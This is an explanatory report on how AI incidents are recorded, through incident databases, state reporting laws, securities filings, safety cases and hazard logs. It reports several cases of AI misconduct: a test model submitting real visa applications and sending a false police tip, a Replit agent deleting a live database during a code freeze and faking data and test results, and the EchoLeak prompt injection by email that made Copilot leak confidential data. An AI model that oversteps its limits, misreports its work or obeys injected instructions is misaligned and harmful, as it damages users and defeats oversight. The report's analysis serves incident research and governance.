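GovAI recommends that legislators include near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use in reporting rules, require independent investigations of the most serious cases, and specify which data developers must keep. Under its proposals, the breach would probably have been reportable in California whether or not anyone was hurt.

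### Visa forms and a false tip

Anthropic disclosed several unintended actions by its models in October 2026. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes one of them. A model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of an American government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been compromised.

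Another model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the delay of roughly two months.

A shorter legal deadline would not have removed most of that delay. California's 15 days start when a developer discovers an incident. New York's 72 hours start when a developer decides that an incident has occurred, or knows enough to reasonably believe so. A company that takes two months to notice an incident and one day to report it meets both deadlines. A company that monitors its models closely has to report sooner and will probably have more to report, like the carmakers whose vehicles transmit their own crash data. In any case, a false tip that injures nobody is not a critical safety incident under either law.

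In response to the disclosures, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. A few days later, it asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official, to design a process for disclosing them. The next day, NIST published voluntary practices with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects civilian networks.

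The agencies define a "super intelligence control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits or human oversight its operator set. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. Hoefer thinks the visa applications look much like such an incident, although neither state's law would have required anyone to report them. The practices also define a near miss as an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

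An event does not qualify as a control incident if an adversary's instructions were the main cause, as in a prompt injection. The vulnerability databases have almost the opposite rule, since most of their categories assume an attacker. An agent's deletion of a customer's files on its own initiative could therefore be a control incident but not a vulnerability, while the same deletion prompted by a stranger's hidden instructions would probably be a vulnerability but not a control incident. Anyone combining the two collections would need to know this, because a fall in control incidents might only mean that investigators had started to find attackers behind events that once looked spontaneous.

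Companies that follow the practices preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, reconstruct what the agent did, look for root causes and write a report. This is close to what Ezell and colleagues said an investigator needs. The practices also contain the most detailed definition of a control failure in American government documents, but that definition has the least legal force because the practices are voluntary.

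### What companies tell investors

Both state laws specify that a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as damage to property. Securities law, by contrast, is concerned with investors. Companies on American stock exchanges must publish annual and quarterly reports, and must report certain events as they happen. They have to disclose "material" risks, which are those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. These filings are public and compulsory, and a company may be liable for misleading statements in them, although nobody designed them as an incident database.

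Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, tested how many known AI incidents appear in company filings. They started with 1,389 incidents in the AI Incident Database from 2019 to 2026 and kept those they could confidently link to an American listed company. That left 307 incidents at 21 companies. For each one, they searched the company's filings from the 12 months after the incident and recorded the most specific disclosure they could find.

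| Most specific disclosure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| A lawsuit or other legal consequence, without a proper description of the incident | 3 | 1.0% |
| General language about the same type of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

On a second look, they thought one of the three legal cases, about a General Motors driving-data product, did identify the incident, which would make the first figure five. They also read every relevant filing for 40 of the incidents without specific disclosure and found their search had missed nothing. With a sample this small, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 7%.

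The general language matched both the technology and the harm in only 84 of the 278 cases, and matched just one of them in the other 194. A warning that chatbots may produce false information, for example, would count as a partial match for an incident in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm.

The disclosed incidents tended to have financial or legal consequences. The property website Zillow reported an impact of about $304 million, and General Motors reported one of about $478 million connected with its subsidiary Cruise. NHTSA's files describe a Cruise crash by its speed, location and injury, whereas General Motors' accounts treat it mainly as a cost.

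Severity made no detectable difference to whether companies disclosed an incident. They gave specific or legal disclosure for two of the 42 severe incidents and four of the 215 limited ones, but seven such cases in total are too few to rule out a fairly large effect. The size and number of a company's other concerns may matter more, since a loss that is important to a smaller company's investors may be trivial at Alphabet. The five companies with the most incidents (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Microsoft and Amazon) disclosed 3 of 254, and the other 16 disclosed 4 of 53. However, at least three of the other 16 companies' four cases involve Zillow or General Motors, so the comparison depends on very few companies.

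None of this means anyone broke the law. Chincholikar and Chawla stress that an incident can be newsworthy without being material. They also did not search press releases, earnings calls or company websites.

A larger study found much more disclosure because it used a looser test. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) combined incidents from the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor and compared 1,901 of them with the filings of the companies involved. It checked whether a company had mentioned the same type of risk, using MIT's 24 subdomains, before the incident and in its next regular filing. Companies had mentioned it both times for 44.5% of incidents and neither time for 50%. They had themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents, close to the smaller study's result.

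Across all the companies, filings mentioned the type of risk behind 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the supply of reliable news or to democratic processes. For example, in November 2024 Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a type of harm Alphabet had already warned about in its filings. That same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut the traffic of independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, and Alphabet did not mention that type of harm in its filings before or afterwards.

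This is good evidence that purpose matters. The incidents came from the same three public collections, and the companies wrote all the filings about themselves. If they had only wanted to hide embarrassing facts, they would have had at least as much reason to leave out their own systems' errors. They disclosed those errors because errors can cost investors money, whereas it is hard to make Alphabet pay for weakening the press.

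The exact percentages are less certain. Language models did most of the labelling, although they agreed well with a human on a sample of 100 incidents. The results also depend on how closely the risk types have to match. Using MIT's seven broad domains instead of its 24 subdomains lowers the share of incidents that the filings never covered from 50% to 42%, and counting any mention of an AI harm as a match lowers it to 26%.

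More disclosure isn't necessarily more informative. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research that found companies' cybersecurity warnings were once associated with later breaches. The association weakened after official guidance in 2011 led companies to mention such risks whether or not they were especially exposed. The same may be happening with AI. In 2023, 12% of S&P 500 companies named AI as a material risk, and by 2025, 72% did. Much of this sixfold increase may reflect lawyers' caution.

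### What lawyers let people write down

Legal categories name a duty and, usually, someone who failed to meet it. An engineer can write that a hiring model gives women lower scores, but to report this under the EU's third type of serious incident, the company has to accept that its system led to a breach of the law on fundamental rights. Reporting under this category is therefore also an admission, so a cautious company has a reason to decide that the facts don't quite fit it.

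New York's legislators tried to make the admission less risky. Their law lets a large developer argue that another person, entity or factor may be responsible for the harm. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, interpret this as letting companies qualify their liability by separating what they controlled from what third parties did. The provision may encourage companies to report, but it may also lead them to blame customers for ignoring instructions or suppliers for sending bad data. An analyst who sorted those reports by cause would then attribute many AI incidents to third parties.

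Lawyers can also keep an explanation out of the record. In the United States, courts generally cannot make a client reveal confidential discussions with a lawyer about legal advice, and a separate rule protects many documents prepared for a lawsuit. Both rules give a company a reason to let its lawyers run the investigation and to put little in writing, though neither makes the underlying facts secret.

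Suppose the pharmacy chain's lawyers hire investigators after the child's illness, and the investigators discover that a manager cancelled the check of the dosage file in March to meet a launch date. They tell the lawyers by telephone, and the only written summary is that the assistant "returned information unsuitable for the patient's age". That sentence is true and would be enough to label the harm, but it omits the cause, so an engineer at another chain could not use it to prevent the same mistake.

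This affects information about causes much more than information about harms. The parents, the hospital and perhaps a newspaper know that the child was ill, whatever the company writes, but often only the company knows why the assistant failed. So even a database with access to every published document would tend to have better information about harms than about causes.

Lawsuits can reveal some of the missing detail, so a database of AI litigation would be a useful source. But courts and lawyers sort cases by legal claim. The parents might sue for negligence, a defective product or misleading advertising, depending on what the local law allows and which claim offers the best chance of compensation. The same wrong dose could then appear under three headings in three states, and the negligence heading might also include a car crash and a wrongful arrest.

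The unit counted also becomes the legal case, so three hundred families who sue together count once, while one family that sues the pharmacy, its software supplier and the model's developer separately counts three times. If the parties settle, there may never be a finding about what went wrong. Harms with no legal remedy would rarely appear, so such a database would probably miss damage to society as a whole, as securities filings do. It would be much better for finding out which legal arguments succeed.

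### Protected reports and public ones

People who want to learn from failures often favour confidential, blame-free reporting of the kind NASA offers pilots. Hoefer notes that without these protections, a candid report could help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as another engineer. GovAI suggests trialling "safe harbours" to protect companies that report early and frankly. Matias and Zhang argue that the RAISE Act gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting, and they want the state to reduce the burden of reporting.

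The argument for a legal duty to report is strongest for near misses, because nobody needs compensation for them and people outside the company would often never learn of them otherwise. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) define incidents to include events that could have caused harm. Researchers at CSET have argued for mandatory reports of near misses as well as incidents of any severity. Sidhu and colleagues warn that a wider duty would mean more work for companies and authorities, particularly if people have to read every report.

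MITRE runs a site where companies can confidentially share AI incidents. Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up* lists model tampering, malicious data and cloned voices among the site's subjects. These are all things that someone else did to the company or with its technology, and companies are presumably more willing to share them than their own mistakes.

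The argument for public reports is that outsiders can act on them. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research in which injuries at American mines fell after their operators had to include safety records in financial filings. They also cite an audit of AI products whose makers reduced the systems' error gaps after the results became public. Mining injuries are easier to define than AI incidents, so the first result may not carry over, but both suggest that publicity can change companies' behaviour. Reports can also tell victims what happened to them. The Philadelphia police, for example, could not have known that a model had sent their tip unless Anthropic told them.

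Public reports also need enforcement, as Cruise's omission of the dragged pedestrian showed. The state laws are fairly mild on enforcement. California's penalty for failing to report is at most $1 million per violation, and it applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers must also report, but the statute sets no penalty for them. New York's maximum rises to $3 million for repeated violations. In both states, only the attorney general can sue.

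California and New York combine the two approaches awkwardly. They exempt incident reports from public records laws, so victims, journalists and rival engineers can't read them. But the authorities may pass the reports to other parts of government, and in New York the office must consider sending them to the attorney general, who brings the cases and can fine developers. NASA's arrangement protects pilots from the agency that could punish them, but New York gives developers no comparable protection from the attorney general.

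It would make more sense to separate the reports by what happened, as American aviation does. Companies could report near misses to a body that cannot punish them, perhaps NIST, and publish a named account when somebody has been harmed. They might still worry that a victim's lawyers would obtain their near-miss reports, so legislators would have to decide how far the protection extends. Broad protection could let companies hide evidence of real injuries by labeling the injuries "near misses".

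Until then, outsiders will have to rely on the yearly summaries. California's first is due in 2027 and will contain only anonymised totals from incidents that met the state's definition. The total for the year in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face could correctly be zero, because the break-in may not have met that definition.

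## Safety cases and hazard logs, which record failures as threats to an argument

Companies send statutory reports after something has gone wrong, but they mostly write safety cases beforehand, to persuade a regulator, a customer or their own managers that a system is safe enough to use. That aim affects which failures they record and what they call them.

### A safety case for the pharmacy assistant

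Suppose the pharmacy chain has to justify the safety of its assistant before launch. Its engineers start with the top-level claim that customers who ask about over-the-counter medicines face no unacceptable risk of injury. They can't test this directly, so they divide it into sub-claims that evidence can support, and they note what would undermine each one.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | A doubt that would defeat it |
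|---|---|---|
| The dosage file is correct | A pharmacist's signed check | Somebody has changed the file since |
| The assistant gives the dose for the right age group | No errors in 2,000 test questions | Every test question stated the child's age, and real parents may leave it out |
| Every known hazard has an adequate control | The hazard log | Some hazards in the log are still open |

Safety engineers call such doubts defeaters. If parents do leave out the age, the 2,000 tests no longer support the second sub-claim, and the argument for the top claim fails even if no child has fallen ill.

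The test result is also weaker evidence than it looks. An assistant that got 0.15% of these questions wrong would still answer 2,000 in a row correctly about one time in 20 (0.9985^2000 ≈ 0.05). If customers asked 100,000 such questions a year, that error rate would mean 150 wrong doses. Nobody can judge whether the evidence is good enough until the engineers decide what error rate they would accept.

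The hazard log lists the ways the system could cause harm and what the team has done about each. The Ministry of Defence's *SMP11. Hazard Log*, a British procedure for military equipment, requires the log to record how the team evaluated each hazard and what risk remains. The log must then contain either a recommendation for further action or a formal statement that the risk is acceptable. It also records what the team decided, when and why, which the people who run public incident databases can seldom find out.

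The pharmacy's log might contain these rows, with severity and likelihood each scored from 1 to 5:

| Hazard | Severity | Likelihood | Control | Likelihood after control | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1: a child gets the adult dose | 4 | 3 | The assistant asks the child's age first | 1 | Closed |
| H2: the dosage file is out of date | 4 | 2 | A pharmacist checks it every month | 1 | Open until the first check |
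| H3: the assistant goes offline | 1 | 5 | The page shows a telephone number | 5 | Accepted |

If the chain multiplies severity by likelihood, the control reduces H1 from 12 to 4. H3 stays at 5, so frequent website outages now rank above the poisoning of a child. A sensible team would override that ranking, but a manager who only sorted the hazards by score might not.

When the child in the example falls ill, the team can record it by raising the likelihood of H1 and reopening the row, or by treating the illness as evidence against the second sub-claim. It would probably do both. If 300 children fell ill in the same way, H1 would still be one row, because each row records a hazard, not a case of illness. A long log may therefore come from a dangerous system or from a thorough team.

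If the assistant shows one customer's questions to another, the leak has no row in the log and contradicts nothing in the argument, because the top claim is about injury. Koopman and Kane (2021) acknowledge this consequence in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, which discusses UL 4600, an American safety standard for driverless cars and other autonomous products. They explain that under the standard, anything outside the safety case is by definition unrelated to safety.

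This gives the people who write a safety case a good deal of power. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that UL 4600 lets them define what "safe" means for their product. The standard limits this freedom with long lists of topics to consider, some of them mandatory. These lists may alert safety case writers to a hazard they would otherwise have missed, but only if the people who wrote the standard thought of it.

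### Who keeps them, and who can read them

Several industries have required safety cases for decades. A company that wants to run an offshore oil or gas installation in Britain or Australia must produce one for a regulator to examine. European railway standards require them too. The regulators therefore hold large numbers of safety cases, but none of the offshore, nuclear or rail regulators seems to offer a public registry that can be searched by type of failure.

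Some individual documents are published. Crossrail's *CRL Railway Level Hazard Structure* (2023), from the project that built a new railway under London, describes how the team copied its hazards and proposed controls into a log and updated them through design and trial running. ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, has published an assessment of the UK HPR1000, a Chinese reactor design. The inspector found significant shortfalls, which the designers addressed in the areas of highest risk, and judged that those remaining did not undermine the conclusions. A reader can learn a lot about one reactor from this assessment, but can't count how often the same shortfall occurs in others.

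The English health service comes closest to requiring safety cases for AI on a large scale. Two mandatory standards, DCB0129 for makers and DCB0160 for the organisations that use their products, cover all health IT systems, including software that helps clinicians make decisions, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. An AI tool that does this therefore needs a clinical safety case. NHS England's supplier requirements, *Clinical Safety*, say each hazard must be tracked in the hazard log from detection to monitoring.

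According to NHS guidance, hospitals and other users have a right to ask the maker for its safety case report. The public has no such general right, though some makers publish their reports anyway. Concentric's *Clinical safety case report* (2025) judges all the identified risks tolerable and adds that ten to twelve hazards also need controls on the hospital's side. NHS Digital has put a safety case and its hazard log online for anyone to download (*An overview of the CDS API Implementation Guide Clinical Safety Case Report*). These two publications do not amount to a national collection.

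Many of the required documents may not exist. Digital Health's *More than 70% of NHS DHTs have no clinical safety assurance* reports that researchers sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in 2025 and got 204 replies. More than 10,000 of the digital technologies these organisations listed, or 70%, had no documented safety assurance. Only 6.4% of the organisations said everything they used was fully assured. A registry built from these files would therefore start with most of its entries blank, although a missing document doesn't make a product dangerous. The researchers also had to ask each organisation separately, which suggests that nobody had a central list.

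BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation* describes proposed ways to identify standard hazards and their causes and to share good practice. Hospitals probably don't have a shared hazard log yet, since they would have little need for this proposal if they did.

The EU's AI Act provides for a public database that registers high-risk AI systems as products. Providers must enter details such as the system's name, its intended purpose and whether it is still on the market. They must also manage risks and keep technical documentation, which authorities can demand, but the Act doesn't require them to put a hazard log or a safety argument in the database. Entries on policing and migration go into a section that the public can't see. Most of the duties for high-risk systems have been postponed, so the database probably contains little so far.

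No public registry of AI safety cases appears to exist as of December 2026, but some documents that AI developers have published in the past two years resemble safety cases in some respects. Anthropic's system cards state a level of risk and cite test results, including red-team results, as support. In October 2025 the company also published a pilot report arguing that its Claude Opus 4 model posed a very low risk of sabotage, along with a review by METR, an outside evaluation group. Google DeepMind's safety framework of September 2025 commits the company to reviewing a safety case before releasing a model that has reached one of the framework's capability thresholds.

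These documents contain claims, evidence and sometimes an outsider's doubts. Each company chooses its own claims, and the documents don't come with a public hazard log that a reader could follow from one model to the next. To count the AI safety arguments that later turned out to be wrong, a reader would have to find the arguments on the companies' websites and then look for the failures somewhere else.

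### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006 an RAF Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. Fuel had reached a hot pipe, most likely after an overflow during air-to-air refuelling. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer, led the independent inquiry and concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the loss.

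BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had finished a safety case for the Nimrod the year before XV230 was lost. The review's executive summary, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". The fire risk from the hot pipe, hazard H73, was in both groups.

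BAE deliberately didn't tell its customer how much of the work was unfinished. The ministry's project team later rated hazard H73 "Tolerable", though it plainly wasn't. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without reading any of BAE's reports.

The hazard that killed the crew therefore had a numbered entry in a log before the aircraft took off. Two of its labels, "Open" and "Unclassified", described the state of the paperwork. Counting the open hazards would have shown how much work remained, but not how likely a fire was. "Tolerable" was a judgement about risk, but it seems to have been based more on the belief that the aircraft was safe than on any analysis of the pipe.

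In November 2004 a hot-air duct had ruptured on another Nimrod, and the review said this should have been a "wake up call". An aviation incident database could have recorded the rupture whatever anyone believed about the fleet, but the rupture would affect a safety case only if someone asked which of the case's claims it contradicted.

Purpose clearly mattered, since the people writing the Nimrod safety case were trying to complete a document that confirmed the aircraft was safe. But the Nimrod also supports the rival explanation, that the safety case drew on poor sources. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that the crews and engineers at the Nimrod's home base, who dealt with the aircraft every day, had no part in drawing up the safety case and that very few of them knew it existed. A safety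 case with the same purpose but better sources might have caught the problem.

Haddon-Cave found similar faults in military safety cases generally. Trivial hazards received as much attention as catastrophic ones, and auditors checked compliance with the process but not whether the argument was good. He also warned about a trap described by Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at York, in which a diagram includes the claim that the team has acceptably dealt with all identified hazards and refers the reader to the hazard log, but the log doesn't clearly support this. The third row of the pharmacy's safety case could easily go wrong in this way.

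Haddon-Cave's remedy was partly to change the documents' purpose. He wanted to call them "Risk Cases" so that authors would think about managing risk instead of assuming safety. Kelly and his colleague John McDermid similarly thought that authors should argue that "the risks are controlled" and point out where they aren't. It is hard to know how much a new name alone would achieve, but an author who sets out to list uncontrolled risks has less reason to close a row in the hazard log early. Haddon-Cave still considered safety cases invaluable when people used them properly.

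### Confirmation bias and independent challenge

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks the difficulty lies in the method itself. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe. In her slides for a talk, *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, Leveson explained that people notice and interpret evidence in ways that confirm the goal they have set. An engineer who has to show that a system is safe will look for evidence of safety, and can always find some. She added that most safety cases she had seen in the literature were wrong.

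Supporters of safety cases largely accept that confirmation bias is a real danger. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), who research safety cases, reject some criticisms as resting on false premises but call this one credible. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, goes further and cites research suggesting that writing a safety case free of the bias is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible.

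One reply is that somebody else should attack the argument. Wilkinson says in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that this is why the British and Australian offshore regimes put so much weight on a rigorous challenge by the regulator. He adds that fixed rules have a similar weakness, since they imply that whoever follows them will be safe. Wilkinson helped develop the British regime and was the main architect of Australia's offshore safety authority, so he was defending his own work, though he also knew it better than most critics.

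Leveson doubts that the challenge can work in many places. In Leveson (2014), *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a post to a safety engineers' mailing list, she argued that reviewers have the same bias as authors and that few regulators can understand every kind of argument a company might use. Regulators also need a lot of staff. By her figures, Britain had about as many offshore inspectors as rigs and Norway had about 100 specialists for 105 installations, while the United States had about 60 inspectors for 3,500 installations. She also pointed out that much of the detail is proprietary, so the public and independent experts can't check it instead.

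The Nimrod example supports both points. Its safety case had an independent adviser, who would have found the open hazards if he had read BAE's reports seriously. He didn't read them, so having him on the contract achieved nothing.

Leveson and Wilkinson also disagree about results. Leveson wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson replied that she gave no source and that North Sea data did not support her claim. Both accept that rigorous studies are scarce. Major disasters are rare, and it is hard to show that a document prevented one. Wilkinson cites a 2003 literature review that found good support for the idea that safety cases help companies identify hazards, in some instances because a company had never examined its operations so systematically before. But the review was about perceived advantages, so it can't show whether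 safety cases reduced deaths.

A second reply is to write the doubts into the safety case. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) does this with "challenge claims", which state how a particular part of an argument could fail. The paper lists 11 against its own proposal for monitoring automated vehicles, including that a warning may come too late to act on and that a safety case may be too large to monitor properly.

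Once the argument includes a doubt, a later failure of that kind already has a category. But the people who write the argument choose the doubts, and they may prefer the ones they can answer. The pharmacy's engineers might write a page about parents leaving out the child's age but never consider that a manager could cancel the check of the dosage file.

### Indicators that can prove a claim wrong

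UL 4600 adds evidence from real use by requiring companies to attach safety performance indicators to the claims in a safety case. Koopman and Kane define an indicator as a measurement and a threshold linked to a particular claim. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false, and the company has to revise its argument or its product.

For the pharmacy, a pharmacist could review a random sample of conversations each week. The second sub-claim might fail if more than one dosage answer in 10,000 was wrong. This error rate would be a leading indicator, because it can reveal a problem before anyone is hurt. The number of children who needed hospital treatment would be a lagging indicator. Ratiu and colleagues note that UL 4600 doesn't allow a company to rely on lagging indicators alone.

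A threshold also obliges the company to know its exposure. Koopman and Kane give the example of a fleet with a budget of one incident of a certain type per 100 million kilometres. Suppose that the fleet has driven 50 million kilometres and that its true rate is exactly on budget. The expected number of incidents is 0.5, and if they happen independently:

**chance of at least one incident = 1 − e^(−0.5) = 39%**

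A single incident is therefore quite compatible with the claim. If the claim were true, three or more incidents would happen only about 1.4% of the time, so they would be good evidence against it.

An indicator that shows no violations is harder to interpret. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) observes that a lack of violations should, intuitively, strengthen confidence in a claim. This holds only if the company would have noticed a violation. A company with poor monitoring, like the carmakers that learn of a crash only when the owner complains, will see few violations and may grow confident for the wrong reason.

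Ratiu and colleagues stress that a claim can also be false while all its indicators look fine, since no measurement catches every way it could fail. They propose a further set of monitors to watch the indicators themselves. One looks for losses that occurred without a warning from any indicator lower in the argument. Such a loss shows that the safety case is missing something, which the engineers can then add.

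This is the best answer so far to failures that the safety argument didn't cover, but it works only after the harm is done, and it depends on what the company counts as a loss. Because the pharmacy defined a loss as an injury, the monitor would detect its assistant making a child ill in a way no engineer had imagined, but would miss a customer's questions appearing on a stranger's screen.

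## Two events across the collections, and what the counts say about risk

In July 2025 an AI coding agent deleted a company's live database without any attacker being involved. A month earlier, security researchers had described how an attacker could make Microsoft's office assistant leak confidential data, although nobody seems to have used the method on a customer. The events differ in both whether there was an attacker and whether there was a known loss, so together they test most of the rules people use to decide what to record.

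### A deleted database and an unused attack

Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was testing an agent from Replit, whose platform writes programs from plain-language requests. He had told the agent to make no changes. Fortune (2025) reported that it nevertheless deleted data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152*, the agent also reportedly made up data and test results and wrongly said the deletion was irreversible, which delayed the recovery. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied that the company had backups. He promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*.

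The other event, EchoLeak, involved Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Outlook and Teams. An attacker could email hidden instructions to an employee, and Copilot might later follow them and send out confidential data. BleepingComputer's *Zero-click AI data leak flaw uncovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) reports that researchers at Aim Labs devised the attack in January 2025 and told Microsoft, which fixed the flaw in May and found no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Journalists called the attack "zero-click" because the victim did not have to open anything, but Kumar and colleagues add that the leak happened only while the user was asking Copilot for something.

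Dark Reading's *Researchers Detail Zero-Click Copilot Exploit 'EchoLeak'* (2025) reports the flaw's severity score as 9.3, or "critical". SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft classed the flaw as AI command injection.

The next table shows how each collection treats the two events. Cells marked "Inferred" are based on the collection's rules or on similar cases, because no entry seems to exist.

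| Collection | Replit deletion | EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Incident 1152, with five reports | Two news reports, linked to no incident |
| OECD monitor | Incident, with economic and reputational harm | Probably an incident (inferred) |
| AIAAIC | Eligible as a public controversy (inferred) | Eligible if mainstream outlets covered it (inferred) |
| CVE list | No record, since nobody exploited a flaw (inferred) | CVE-2025-32711, severity 9.3 |
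| Agent Incident Registry | Realised harm | Demonstrated, without realised harm |
| Red-team reports | Only if testers tried ordinary work during a freeze (inferred) | The kind of attack testers look for (inferred) |
| Crash and disengagement reports | Out of scope, no vehicle (inferred) | Out of scope, no vehicle (inferred) |
| EU, California and New York reports | No duty to report in 2025 (inferred) | No duty to report in 2025 (inferred) |
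| Company filings | None, since Replit had no listed shares (inferred) | At most a general warning about security (inferred) |
| Safety case | Defeats a claim that the agent obeys a freeze (inferred) | Defeats a claim that a stranger's email cannot release data (inferred) |

These two events would count as one AI incident in the AI Incident Database and one in the CVE list, but the event would be different in each. They have two records in the Agent Incident Registry, one of them with harm, and would probably count as two incidents in the OECD monitor.

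The AI Incident Database offers the clearest comparison because it holds news stories about both events. Its editors attached Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* (2025) and four other articles to incident 1152. They also stored the BleepingComputer and Dark Reading articles on EchoLeak, but linked neither to an incident. They probably applied their inclusion rule, which requires harm or near harm, and treated EchoLeak as an "issue". A backlog is an unlikely reason, since both EchoLeak articles have lower report numbers than the one from Tom's Hardware.

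The OECD's software is less strict. OECD's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT Deep Research Agent Enables Gmail Data Theft* (2025) concerns a flaw that researchers at the security company Radware found in an OpenAI product and that closely resembles EchoLeak. According to the machine-written explanation, nobody had confirmed any exploitation, but "the vulnerability itself constitutes an incident". Under the OECD's definitions, the flaw was a hazard, because it could plausibly have led to harm but had not been shown to have done so.

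Another explanation, in OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026), treats a patch as evidence of harm. It argues that Microsoft patched a later Copilot flaw after attackers had exploited it, which "confirms the harm was realized". The summary on the same page names no victim and says only that the security company Varonis discovered the flaw and Microsoft patched it. Microsoft also patched EchoLeak, although there was no sign of an attack. OECD's *Vulnerabilities in Microsoft Copilot Exposed at Black Hat USA* (2024) contains conflicting explanations. One cites "actual harms" from a conference demonstration, while another, for a Wired article, says no actual harm was reported and calls the event a hazard.

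Even the OECD's record of the real loss, *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), contains a doubtful detail. It refers to "permanent data loss", although Replit said it had backups. The entry is dated 19 July, a day before Masad announced the backups, and a system that summarizes the first day's news could easily miss that.

### What developers and researchers expect to go wrong

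Incident records can also show what experts overlook, if the records and the experts' lists are comparable. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares three lists: the AI risks that developers name, those that researchers name, and the harms in the AI Incident Database.

The developers' list came from model cards, the pages where developers document their models on the Hugging Face site. Of 461,181 cards, 64,116 had a section on risks. About 85% of those sections had no real content, mostly because the developer had left the template's default text in place. The remaining 9,668 cards mentioned risks 37,401 times, and Rao and colleagues removed the repeats to get 2,863 different risks. The researchers' list was MIT's repository of 967 risks from 43 published frameworks, and the third list had 869 incidents.

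| Category | Developers' mentions | Researchers' risks | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias, toxicity and system failures | 81% | about 40% | 51% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human control | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers differ most from the incidents on malicious use, by 18 percentage points. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone make up 15% of the incidents. Developers put bias and toxicity at 44%, compared with 27% of incidents. Researchers differ most from the incidents on social, economic and environmental harm, which they name more than four times as often as it appears in the incidents.

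Rao and colleagues call malicious use and misinformation researchers' blind spots. But they defend the researchers' interest in social and economic harm as forward-looking, since such harm develops slowly and journalists often miss it. If so, news coverage also inflates the share of every other category. Suppose the database held only a fifth of the social, economic and environmental harms that even-handed coverage would have produced. Adding the missing incidents would raise those harms from 4% to 17% of the total and lower malicious use from 22% to 19%. Both figures would be very close to the researchers' own, and their blind spot about malicious use would almost disappear.

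Labelling may also explain part of the gap between researchers and incidents, which is only five percentage points. A language model sorted the incidents, whereas people sorted the researchers' risks. When Rao and colleagues tried the model on the same 967 risks, it put 32 of them (3%) into malicious use that the human coders had not.

The developers' gap is much too large for either explanation, but copied warnings affect it. Rao and colleagues used all 37,401 mentions for the comparison, so a warning that developers had copied onto a thousand cards counted a thousand times. They point out that the other lists contain repeats too, but the database's editors had already merged 4,406 news reports into the 869 incidents, and nobody had merged the copied warnings. Developers probably do neglect fraud, since few of them can see what strangers will do with a model, but the 4% also partly reflects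 how often they copy one another's warnings.

Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, studied the concerns of people who build software on models that somebody else trained. They analysed interviews with 16 developers, surveyed 86 more, and sorted 874 incidents from the AI Incident Database by the concerns raised in the interviews. An incident could match several concerns.

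| Concern | Interviewees who raised it (of 16) | Average importance in survey (of 5) | Incidents (of 874) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults in the model's original training data | 5 | 4.52 | 4 (0.5%) |
| Leaks of private data from the model | 8 | 4.55 | 18 (2%) |
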